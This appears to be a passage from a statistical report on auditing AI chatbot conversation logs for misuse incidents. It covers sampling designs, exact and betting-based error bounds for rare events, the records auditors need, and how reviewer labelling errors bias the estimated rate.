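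Pinterest monitors uneven weights with an *effective sample size*, (Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ², where aᵢ = Cᵢ/pᵢ. It equals m when all the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. It is useful as a warning of uneven weights but is a poor measure of precision for rare incidents. For the 2,000/8,000 split it is about 8,000, although a simple random sample would need about 39,000 labels to match that split's margin. The formula does not use the labels, so it does not reflect the precision gained by reading more conversations where incidents are common. Pinterest's dashboards also track the share of violations in the sample.

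The size of the floor matters more for chat logs than Pinterest's simulation suggests. Violating items in the main simulation almost never have scores below 0.1, so it hardly tests violations that the classifier scores near zero. Suppose a developer applies the method to its 10,000,000 conversations, counting each one once. The average score is 0.01, and one incident scores 0.0001. With a negligible floor, that incident has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the 10,000 conversations reviewed. If reviewers find it, it represents 100,000 conversations and adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. With a floor of 0.01, the incident has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed, and finding it adds 0.02 points.

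### Letting the classifier choose the next label

*Active inference* takes this further by combining uneven sampling with the debiased estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the classifier's prediction where it is confident and collect more labels where it is unsure. Let fᵢ be the prediction for conversation i, πᵢ the probability of reviewing it, and ξᵢ equal 1 if reviewers label it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

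θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

The sum covers the whole log. If every πᵢ is the same, this is essentially the debiased estimate with full correction. For a fixed log and a fixed classifier, its variance is

(1/N²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1/πᵢ − 1)

The best rule selects each conversation with probability proportional to the typical size of the classifier's error on it. Nobody knows that size in advance, so for yes/no labels Zrnic and Candès use 2 × min(q, 1 − q), where q is the classifier's estimated probability that the label is 1. In one of their experiments, their method, active inference, needed over 80% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling without a classifier.

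This uncertainty score is poorly suited to rare incidents. If the classifier's probabilities q are accurate, the typical error is √(q(1 − q)), which is close to √q when q is small. A conversation with a 1% chance of being an incident should therefore be 10 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 0.01% chance, but the score makes it 100 times as likely. The developer will read too few of the conversations that look safest, even if the classifier is not overconfident.

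A few confident misses can cancel the whole gain. If just 100 incidents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of review, they alone would produce a margin of about ±0.062 points, the same as all 10,000 incidents do in a simple random sample without a classifier. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

πᵢ = (1 − τ) × (uncertainty-based probability) + τ × n/N

With τ = 0.5, every conversation has at least half the chance of being selected that it would have under uniform sampling. The margin of error is therefore at most about 41% wider than with uniform sampling and the same classifier. Pinterest's floor has the same effect, and with γ = 1 and equal exposure, a floor equal to the average score corresponds to τ = 0.5.

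In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use estimates of the classifier's errors to choose the mix of active and uniform sampling. In a test on election survey data with a poorly trained model, active sampling alone was less precise than uniform sampling, but the mixture was more precise than either. Their guarantee that the mixture is never worse applies only to large samples with good error estimates, though they add a safeguard for bad estimates. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness of active sampling by learning a smooth sampling rule that minimises the variance.

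The developer can also update the classifier during the audit. In the sequential version of active inference, the developer goes through the log once and must decide whether to label each conversation before moving to the next. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the developer can choose the next conversation from all those still unlabelled. Each step produces an estimate by adding the known labels to the predictions for the rest, then correcting the total by the prediction error on the newly chosen conversation divided by its probability of selection. The final estimate is the average of these. The proof requires each unlabelled conversation's chance of selection to be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be under uniform sampling, and the researchers used half. When labels were few, intervals from all three methods with classifier-guided sampling still fell well short of their stated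 coverage on rare credit-card fraud.

Liu and colleagues' comparison is another reason for caution. Their adaptation of the robust method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems but beat simple proportional stratification for only four. A developer reporting to a regulator will usually do better with a few strata and quotas fixed in advance. Active inference makes more sense for internal research, where a team can experiment and outsiders don't have to check every step.

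### What an outsider needs to recompute the estimate

Anyone can recompute a stratified estimate from six numbers. If a log contains 27,980 flagged and 9,972,020 unflagged conversations, and reviewers found 572 incidents in a sample of 2,000 flagged conversations and 2 in a sample of 8,000 unflagged ones, the estimated rate is 0.105%, plus or minus 0.035 percentage points. An auditor needs a fuller record to check that these numbers came from the sample the developer describes.

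| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of all conversations in the sampling frame, with their flags, scores and strata | Recount the strata and look for exclusions |
| Classifier version and threshold | Rerun the classifier on some of the log |
| Sampling code, random seed and time of the draw | Repeat the draw and compare the selected conversations |
| Selection probability of every sampled conversation | Recompute the weights |
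| Every label, with the reviewer and the version of the definition | Recompute the rate and have others review the same conversations |
| Selected conversations that nobody labelled, with reasons | See whether the developer dropped or replaced any |
| Formula and any weights on the flags | Reproduce the estimate and its interval |

The developer has to save the selection probabilities when it draws the sample. If it later retrains the classifier and overwrites the old scores, nobody can reconstruct the weights from the labels. For every run, Pinterest saves the sampled identifiers, the weights, the labels, and the versions of the prompt, policy and labelling model. It also saves the cutoff key from the draw, which analysts need to approximate the selection probabilities when the sample is drawn without replacement.

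Adaptive methods need a much longer record. In Wu and colleagues' method, the classifier and the selection probabilities can change after every label, so 10,000 reviews may involve 10,000 versions of the predictions for 10,000,000 conversations. To calculate the estimate, the developer can save just four numbers per step: the total of the predictions for unlabelled conversations, and the chosen conversation's prediction, selection probability and label. To verify those numbers, an auditor would have to replay the training in the original order, with the same starting model, code and random seeds.

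## Error bounds when incidents are rare

A developer that splits its 10,000 reviews into 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged conversations gets half the margin of error of a simple random sample, but its 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. In the running example, the designs with wider textbook intervals have better coverage.

| Design, 10,000 reviews | Typical margin (points) | Real coverage of the "95%" interval |
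|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, labels alone | ±0.062 | 93% |
| Simple random sample, full correction with flags | ±0.092 | 94% |
| 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged | ±0.031 | 80% |

### Why the textbook interval fails

Of the 9,972,020 unflagged conversations, 2,000 are incidents, or about 1 in 5,000. The chance that 8,000 random reviews contain none of them is

(1 − 2,000/9,972,020)^8,000 ≈ 0.20

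In those samples, the estimated variance among unflagged conversations is also zero. The developer therefore reports 0.080%, plus or minus 0.006 percentage points. This interval includes no uncertainty about incidents the classifier missed, and it excludes the true rate of 0.10%.

If reviewers find between one and six missed incidents, the interval almost always contains the true rate. In the roughly 0.1% of samples where they find seven or more, the interval is usually too high. Coverage is therefore about 80%, and when the interval misses the true rate, it is almost always too low.

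The textbook formula assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and that the standard error is about right either way. When incidents are rare, a sample with too few of them gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true value.

A better classifier can make this worse. If it missed 1,000 incidents instead of 2,000, the interval would cover the true rate only 58% of the time. With 5,000 missed incidents, coverage would be about 90%. (It also recovers if the classifier misses almost nothing, because the flagged conversations then account for nearly the whole rate.)

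Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about the same problem in tests of language models, where an interval has zero width if the model gets every question right or every question wrong. They also found poor coverage with the bootstrap, which measures how much the estimate varies across thousands of new samples drawn from the original one. The bootstrap can't help a developer whose reviewers found no missed incidents, because every new sample will also contain none.

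Accountants had this problem decades ago, since errors in a company's books are often rare. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Academies, the auditor Kenneth Stringer pointed out in 1963 that a sample without errors gives an estimated standard deviation of zero. Neter and Loebbecke later tested several estimators on populations built from real audit data, drawing 600 samples of 100 items from each population. One was the difference estimator, which has the same formula as the debiased estimate. Its nominal 95.4% intervals contained the true total only 21% to 31% of the time when 0.5% of items were wrong, and 30% to 42% of the time when 1% were wrong.

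The report also includes Frost and Tamura's calculations of how often the true total error exceeds the upper end of a 95% interval. This should happen 2.5% of the time.

| Errors expected in the sample | True total above the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |
| 128 | 4.5% |

How often the error bounds fail depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors in the sample. A sample of 800 items with 1% errors does no better than a sample of 100 with 8%, since the expected number is eight in both. The problem is worse here than it would be for yes/no labels because a few large errors made up much of the total. A developer whose sampled conversations carry very unequal weights faces a similar problem.

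### The card-fraud experiment

Wu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real data when they tested their adaptive sampling method on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. At their smallest budget, each method could label 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often the interval within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contained the true fraud rate.

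| Method | How it chooses transactions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Uniformly at random | 92.1% |
| PPI | Uniformly at random | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | Guided by the classifier | 82.0% |
| Pro-Active Inference | Guided by the classifier | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Guided by the classifier | 63.4% |

The researchers suspect two causes. First, frauds are so rare that even a uniform sample would contain only 5.6 of them on average. Second, the initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, and methods that label mostly uncertain cases can easily miss them. Finding one of these frauds raises both the estimate and the standard error, because the labelled transaction represents many others. A sample that contains none gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

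The guided methods give every case at least half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, but a fraud with a near-zero score still has only about a 1.3% chance of being labelled. If all 39 confident misses had this minimum chance, a sample would contain none of them 61% of the time, compared with 37% under uniform sampling. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and didn't run a test to separate the two causes.

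The comparison of interval widths leaves out the fraud data, because a narrow interval with poor coverage is no improvement. On the other seven datasets, all the methods had coverage close to 95%. Good coverage on datasets like those seven is therefore weak evidence that an interval will work when one conversation in a thousand is an incident.

### Exact limits and the rule of three

A developer can avoid the bell curve by working directly with the probabilities of drawing each number of incidents. If reviewers find x incidents in n conversations, the exact upper limit U is the rate at which they would have only a 5% chance of finding x or fewer:

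Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations from n. The two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses 2.5% for each limit, with the lower limit based on the chance of finding x or more. Its coverage is at least 95% for every possible rate and sample size, so it meets the definition of an honest error bound.

When reviewers find nothing, the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, and U is very close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report that none of their patients has had a certain complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 test prompts, its true rate of harmful outputs on such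 prompts could still be as high as 0.57%.

If reviewers find no incidents in 8,000 unflagged entries, the upper limit on the incident rate among them is 0.037%. That rate would mean about 3,730 missed incidents in the log, well above the actual 2,000.

No other method can lower this limit much. Suppose a formula gave an upper limit of 0.02% after 8,000 clean reviews. If the true share were slightly above 0.02%, reviewers would find no incidents in about 20% of samples of that size, and the limit would be too low each time. A formula that is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true share, has to set the limit at about 3/n or higher after n clean reviews.

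Exact intervals are usually wider than textbook ones, but the difference can be modest. With 10 incidents in a simple random sample of 10,000, the textbook interval runs from 0.038% to 0.162%. The exact interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, about 10% wider. Its higher upper limit helps because the textbook interval most often misses the true rate by falling below it.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. They prefer the Wilson interval, which uses a better approximation than the textbook interval, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each rate is. Both performed well in their simulations, where the textbook 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and averaged the results, so very rare events had little effect on the averages. With 8,000 reviews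 and a true rate just below 1 in 45,000, the 95% Wilson interval covers the true rate only about 84% of the time. The Wilson interval is reasonable for ordinary test scores, but a developer that promises a regulator 95% coverage whatever the true rate should use Clopper–Pearson.

But changing the interval formula does not add information. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends judging the margin of error relative to the rate itself, and finds that by this measure four common intervals, including the textbook and exact ones, perform fairly similarly for a given sample size. In a simple random sample, the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of incidents found. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 100 incidents. If the rate is 0.1%, finding that many takes about 100,000 reviews.

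### Combining flagged and unflagged conversations

An exact limit for each stratum doesn't yet give a limit for the whole log. The simplest solution is to divide the 5% chance of error between the strata, compute an upper limit for each and add them in proportion to the log:

upper bound = (flagged share of log × upper limit for flagged) + (unflagged share × upper limit for unflagged)

The bound can fail only if at least one of the two limits fails, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer may divide the 5% unevenly, as long as it chooses the split before seeing the labels. Here it makes sense to assign 4.5% to the unflagged conversations, where most of the uncertainty is, and 0.5% to the flagged ones.

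If reviewers find 572 incidents among the 2,000 flagged conversations and none among the 8,000 unflagged ones, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.126%. The flagged part of the bound is 0.088% and the unflagged part is 0.039%. The table shows how the bound grows when reviewers find incidents among the unflagged conversations.

| Missed incidents found | Chance of this result | Textbook 95% interval | 95% upper bound |
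|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.074% to 0.086% | 0.126% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.067% to 0.118% | 0.148% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.070% to 0.140% | 0.168% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.075% to 0.160% | 0.186% |

Every bound in the last column is above the true rate of 0.10%. The method is more conservative than necessary in this example, but the developer can't know that in advance.

The bound tightens if staff read all 27,980 flags, because the full 5% error probability and all 10,000 audit reviews can then go to the unflagged conversations. If reviewers find two missed incidents, reading every flag lowers the upper bound from 0.168% to 0.143%.

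Adding separate limits gives a much wider interval when there are many strata, because it assumes that every stratum could be at its limit at once. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares this approach with a single interval for pooled data. In a simplified case with equally sized strata, adding the limits widens the interval by a factor of at least the square root of the number of strata, so an interval from ten score bands would be at least about 3.2 times as wide. A developer has to accept the wider interval if it wants to report a valid limit for each band, but not if it wants only the overall rate.

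The developer gets the pooled interval by picking a stratum at random, with known probabilities, before each review and weighting the label to correct for the uneven sampling. The weighted labels form one series whose average is the overall rate, so the developer doesn't need to divide the 5% between strata. Hait also describes a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) that keeps the strata separate but combines their evidence. It rejects a possible overall rate only if the labels are inconsistent with every way of dividing that rate among the strata.

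Some formulas that hold at any sample size are useless for rare incidents. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an interval for the average of any numbers between 0 and 1, using only the sample size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to stratified audits. With Wₕ for the share of the log in stratum h and nₕ for its number of reviews, the 95% margin is

√(ln(40)/2 × Σₕ Wₕ²/nₕ)

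For the 2,000/8,000 split, the margin is ±1.5 percentage points, 15 times the true rate. The formula has to allow for labels that vary as much as coin flips, although almost all the labels here are zero. To reduce the margin to ±0.031 points, the developer would need about 19 million reviews, nearly twice the number of conversations in the log.

### Bounds for scores and unequal weights

Exact binomial limits work for yes/no labels when every conversation in a stratum has the same chance of selection. They don't work directly if conversations have different weights, or if the developer corrects a classifier's scores and the errors can be any number between −1 and 1. *Betting-based intervals* can handle both cases and account for how much the data vary.

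*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses a series of betting games to construct confidence sets for an average. To test whether the true average could be m, a statistician starts with $1 and, before each review, bets on whether the result will be above or below m. The payouts are fair if m is correct, so no strategy can make money on average, and the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The method excludes m if the statistician reaches $20, and the values it doesn't exclude form the 95% confidence set.

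Suppose the developer wants to rule out that 0.1% or more of unflagged conversations are incidents, so it starts with $1 and bets that the share is lower. If it always bets as much as the rules allow, it multiplies its money by 1/(1 − 0.001) after each harmless conversation and loses everything at the first incident. It reaches $20 after 2,995 harmless conversations, which agrees with the rule of three.

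A more cautious developer bets half as much. It needs about 6,000 harmless conversations to reach $20, but an incident only halves its money. With one incident, it needs about 7,400 reviews, compared with about 4,740 for the exact binomial limit. This flexibility requires more reviews, so the developer should use the exact limit if its labels are a simple yes or no.

For a debiased estimate, the developer can rescale the errors (flag or score minus label) to lie between 0 and 1, then apply a betting-based interval to them. In the original PPI paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee the 1.96 interval's coverage only as the samples grow, but they also prove a version that holds for any sample size. It splits the 5% chance of missing the true value between an interval for the average prediction and one for the correction. A developer that has scored its entire log knows the average score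 exactly, so it can use the full 5% for the correction. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) develops another way to combine predictions with betting.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) constructs betting-based confidence sets for sampling with unequal weights. These sets are valid for any sampling strategy, including one that changes as the labels come in, but their width depends on the largest weight any conversation could have. If some conversations are B times less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling, and reviewers find no incidents among n sampled conversations, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 3B/n.

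With 10,000 reviews and the safeguard from the fraud experiment, B is 2 and the limit is 0.06%. If the sample favors the riskiest-looking conversations so heavily that others have only a hundredth of the chance of being drawn that they would have under uniform sampling, the limit is 3%. A different formula could not fix this, because all the incidents might be among the conversations least likely to be drawn. A developer that plans to report a valid upper bound should therefore set a much higher floor on selection probabilities than one concerned only with the average precision of its estimates.

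Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, also make betting-based intervals narrower. They choose the bets so that the interval is as narrow as the textbook one in large samples and its coverage still holds in small ones. Earlier betting methods gave wider intervals however large the sample. In simulations of 99% intervals, the new method beat the best earlier betting method for every distribution tested once the sample was large enough. They also extended it to sampling from a fixed list without repeats, which is how a developer draws conversations from a log. But a sample with two missed incidents isn't large in this sense, and no betting strategy can avoid the limit set by the rule of three.

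### How many reviews it takes

The table shows how many unflagged conversations reviewers must read to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence. *Miss rate* here means the share of unflagged conversations that are incidents. The second column shows the number of missed incidents at that rate in the running example.

| Miss rate to rule out | Missed incidents in the log | Reviews if none is an incident | If one is | If two are |
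|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,972 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 997 | 29,960 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

These numbers assume that the log is much larger than the sample. The last row doesn't quite meet that assumption, so reviewers who found no incidents would need to read only about 2.6 million of the 10 million conversations. At five minutes per review, the first row takes about 250 hours and the second about 2,500. The last would take over 200,000 hours, which isn't feasible for human reviewers.

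The last row matters most for the most serious misuse. Suppose 10 of the 8,000 confirmed incidents concern biological weapons, and the developer wants to show that its classifier catches at least half of such conversations. It has to show that the classifier missed no more than 10, or about 1 in 1,000,000. Even if the audit found none in its 8,000 reviews, the classifier could still have missed about 3,730, which would put its recall below 1%. A random sample can support a statement about misuse overall, but for weapons conversations the developer needs other evidence, such as planted test conversations or targeted searches by experts.

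Kaur similarly concludes that when a harm is rare enough, adding test prompts becomes impractical, and the only option left is a more sensitive way to provoke or detect it.

A developer should also plan for more reviews than the smallest number in a table row. With 2,995 reviews, it can rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 only if reviewers find no missed incidents. At the example's true miss rate of 1 in 5,000, they would still find at least one 45% of the time. With 8,000 reviews, the developer can rule out 1 in 1,000 if reviewers find three or fewer missed incidents, which would happen 92% of the time. It also has to fix the number of reviews in advance, because the exact limits no longer hold if it keeps reading until the result looks good enough.

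Proving an improvement is harder still. Suppose the developer updates its classifier and wants to show that the miss rate has fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. By Kaur's formula, the developer would need about 23,000 reviews without an incident to raise its prior odds in favor of the lower rate tenfold. Even if the miss rate has halved, a sample of that size has only a 10% chance of containing no incidents.

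### When to ask for an upper bound

A regulator usually wants to know whether misuse could be more common than a developer reports. A one-sided 95% upper limit answers this directly. It puts the full 5% chance of error on the upper side, whereas a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so the one-sided limit is lower. If 8,000 reviews find no misuse, the one-sided upper limit is 0.037%, compared with 0.046% for the upper end of a two-sided interval.

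*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact lower limits on the rate of rare harmful outputs are often zero, because getting a higher limit takes a very large sample. The confirmed flags give a better minimum for the whole log. If staff have read every flag and confirmed 8,000 incidents, the rate is at least 0.08%, whatever the audit finds.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains that accountants and government agencies often care about one side of an interval, though which side varies. An auditor who overstates the value of a client's assets risks being sued, so the auditor needs a reliable upper bound on overstatement errors. A tax agency that extrapolates from a sample of disallowed expenses wants a reliable lower bound on the correction, to avoid charging too much tax. By the same logic, a regulator deciding whether a developer's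 safeguards are adequate should look at the upper bound on the incident rate, but to fine the developer for exceeding a limit, the regulator should have to show that the lower bound is above that limit.

Reporting an upper bound also gives a developer more reason to look for missed incidents because the bound, unlike a count of confirmed incidents, tends to fall as reviewers read more. If the developer reads 1,000 unflagged conversations and finds no incidents, it has to report that up to 0.30% of unflagged conversations could be incidents. If it reads 30,000 and still finds none, the bound falls to 0.01%.

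An upper bound depends on both the amount of misuse and the number of conversations reviewed. Two developers with identical traffic will report different bounds if one reviews more conversations, and a small company that can't afford many reviews will look dangerous even if misuse is rare. A bound may also fall from one quarter to the next because the sample grew, with no change in misuse. Regulators should therefore ask for the estimate and the number of reviews alongside the bound, and compare developers or quarters by the estimates and their uncertainty.

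A bound can also be too cautious to be useful. Stringer's method for auditing accounts gives an upper bound on the total error even when the sample contains no errors. In many simulations its coverage was at least the stated level, though nobody had proved that it always is. But when most errors are small, the bound can greatly overstate the total, and the auditor may then draw more samples or ask the client to correct accounts that were fine. If a regulator sets the permitted rate at 0.12%, the developer in the running example complies with a true rate of 0.10%, but the 2,000/8,000 audit can't prove it even if reviewers find no missed incidents. The regulator has to decide whether such a developer must pay for more reviews or is presumed to comply.

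## Reviewer mistakes and conversations missing from the logs

An exact upper bound allows for an unlucky sample, but not for reviewers who label conversations wrongly or for conversations missing from the log. Reading more conversations fixes neither problem and only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

### How reviewer errors reach the estimate

If reviewers make mistakes, the debiased estimate still cancels the classifier's errors. But on average it then equals the share of the log that reviewers would label as incidents, which can differ from the incident rate θ. Write L for that share, r for the reviewers' recall and f for their false positive rate. The equation for the flag rate then applies to reviewers too:

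L = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

bias = L − θ = f × (1 − θ) − (1 − r) × θ

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives this bias for people who grade AI answers. The bias does not depend on the classifier's quality or the sample size.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of incidents (r) and wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations as incidents (f). If the true rate is 0.10%, they would label 0.19% of the log as incidents, because missed incidents subtract 0.01 percentage points and false ones add 0.10. By the same calculation, Dobi and colleagues put the overcount at 90% for Pinterest's labelling model, and it approaches 100% as recall becomes perfect. The two errors cancel when the true rate is f/(1 − r + f), or about 1% here. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that level and too low when it is above.

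In the audit of 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged conversations, the unflagged sample would contain an average of 1.6 real incidents. On average, reviewers would find 1.4 of these and wrongly label eight other conversations as incidents. Each conversation in this sample represents 1,247 unflagged conversations, so the developer would estimate about 12,000 missed incidents when there are 2,000. If reviewers instead raised no false alarms but overlooked half the incidents, they would have a 45% chance of finding none in the sample, compared with 20% for perfect reviewers.

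Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated how such errors affect the intervals. Each of their 1,000 runs had 50,000 records, about 43% of them positive. Two error-prone coders labelled a random tenth of the records, and an expert decided the correct label for a random subset of those. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the share of positives.

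| Scenario | One coder's labels alone | Classifier corrected with both coders' labels | Expert review added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier, careful coders | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| Realistic | 69% | 57% | 95% |
| Weak classifier, unreliable coders | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Correcting the classifier with the coders' labels gave lower coverage than using one coder's labels and no classifier, because the correction made the intervals narrower but left the estimates nearly as far from the truth. Averaged over all the runs, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point, apparently because the coders erred in different directions in different runs. A regulator gets only one run, with one team of reviewers, so it can't average out these errors.

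### How reliable the labels are

OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians judging whether a chatbot's replies were desirable in serious mental health situations. This is probably the best-known figure on the subject, but it can't be used for r or f, because the clinicians weren't deciding whether a conversation was an incident and the situations were much harder than ordinary traffic. Reviewers who mistook even a tenth of harmless conversations for incidents would report an incident rate above 10%.

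If the incident is a harmful reply, though, the reviewer's job is to judge the reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts. Their reliability scores were between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because of different priorities, not carelessness. One put safety first, while the others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Averaging their ratings may give a score that matches none of their judgments.

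Experts can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk reached a reliability of about 0.77, and an AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The two studies used different rubrics and conversations, so a developer can't assume its own reviewers will do as well as either group and has to measure how consistently they apply its own definition.

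A longer definition helps, but people may not follow it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave human annotators and AI models from three companies detailed written rules, with over 300 lines for harassment alone. The table shows how many of every 1,000 conversations from HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests, did not get a unanimous label for the user's intent.

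| Category | Three people | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Human reviewers tended to file a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, without checking whether it also met the definition of non-violent crime. They also marked death threats with no identifiable target, which the rules excluded.

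Two leading models checked conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for harassing content. Given a one-paragraph definition, they disagreed on 47 of every 1,000 conversations. With the detailed rules, they disagreed on 1.5 of every 1,000, which is still more than the one incident per 1,000 that a 0.1% incident rate would produce. The models could also agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data.

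Checks against human labels suggest that AI labellers still make many mistakes. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a language model marked chat messages that endorsed a delusion, and its labels were compared with the most common verdict of three people. Its precision was 67% for users' messages and 75% for the chatbot's, and its recall was 80% and 82%. The three people agreed only moderately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement among human labellers in logs from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of those users' messages. In ordinary traffic, where it is far rarer, a labeller with the same error rates would have much lower precision.

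Researchers tend to do the least validation on the rarest harms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI model may undermine users' own judgment, compared its classifiers with one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The better classifier by one measure matched that person's severity rating exactly 74% of the time. The researchers did less validation on cases where the harm had actually occurred, because there were so few examples.

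Professional reviewers also raise too many false alarms for an incident audit. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, a single trained reviewer's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of a panel of three AI models, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items. The test set probably contains more borderline items than a random sample would, but the reviewer's rate would have to be at least 27 times lower on random conversations to reach the 0.1% in the example.

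### Reviewers who rarely see an incident

People also label differently when there is little to find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51% of those images on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting favours the usual answer, which was wrong for these images.

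Incidents are a hundred times rarer than those cells, but it isn't clear that log reviewers would miss even more. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but mainly if they got feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes began to count borderline items as members of the rare category. A log reviewer might therefore overlook fraud or start to see it in ordinary sales emails. The experiments in the paper's meta-analysis had targets in at least 1% of trials, so they don't settle what happens at 0.1%.

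Epping and colleagues tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. Workers got feedback on test images mixed in with the real ones. When half of the test images were positive, instead of a fifth, workers missed fewer of the real positives but raised more false alarms. For an incident rate of 0.1%, this change would make the estimate worse on its own, because one extra false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations adds more to the estimate than all the real incidents do. The remedy works better if experts then check every conversation the reviewers marked.

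### What a second review can repair

Checking every positive label takes little work. In a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations, the reviewers in the example would label about 19 as incidents, and 9 of those labels would be correct. An expert who rereads those 19 without error will reject the 10 false positives, which lowers the estimate from 0.19% to 0.09%. The estimate is now slightly too low, because the expert doesn't reread the conversations labelled harmless, and one of those is an incident.

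The alternative is to measure f and subtract its effect with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Dobi and colleagues suggest making this correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, a tenth of the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Confirming that f is lower than that would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with known labels, so rereading 19 conversations is clearly the better option.

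Finding the incidents that reviewers missed is harder. Chew and Williams recommend that experts reread a random selection of the cases coders agreed on, as well as those they disagreed on. Two coders can make the same mistake on a difficult case, so a majority vote won't reveal it. The developer then weights each reread case as in the main audit.

This works well for common outcomes, but the rule of three applies again when incidents are rare. To show that at most 0.01% of the harmless labels are wrong, experts would have to reread about 30,000 conversations labeled harmless and find no incidents.

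A more practical test is to plant known incidents among the conversations that reviewers read. If reviewers catch 180 of 200 planted incidents, their recall on such incidents is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. But somebody has already recognised every planted incident, so recall on subtler ones may be lower. The developer must remove the planted incidents before calculating the rate.

Whatever errors remain can go into a *sensitivity range*, which shows how much the answer depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If their recall is at least r₀ and their false positive rate at most f₀, then

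L − f₀ ≤ θ ≤ L / r₀

If reviewers would label L = 0.10% of the log as incidents, with a recall of at least 70% and a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, the incident rate is between 0.05% and 0.14%. To include sampling error, the developer replaces L with its confidence limits. The 2,000/8,000 audit with two missed incidents had an upper bound of 0.168%, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 0.24%. The false positive rate doesn't affect the upper bound, because false positives can only increase the share labeled as incidents.

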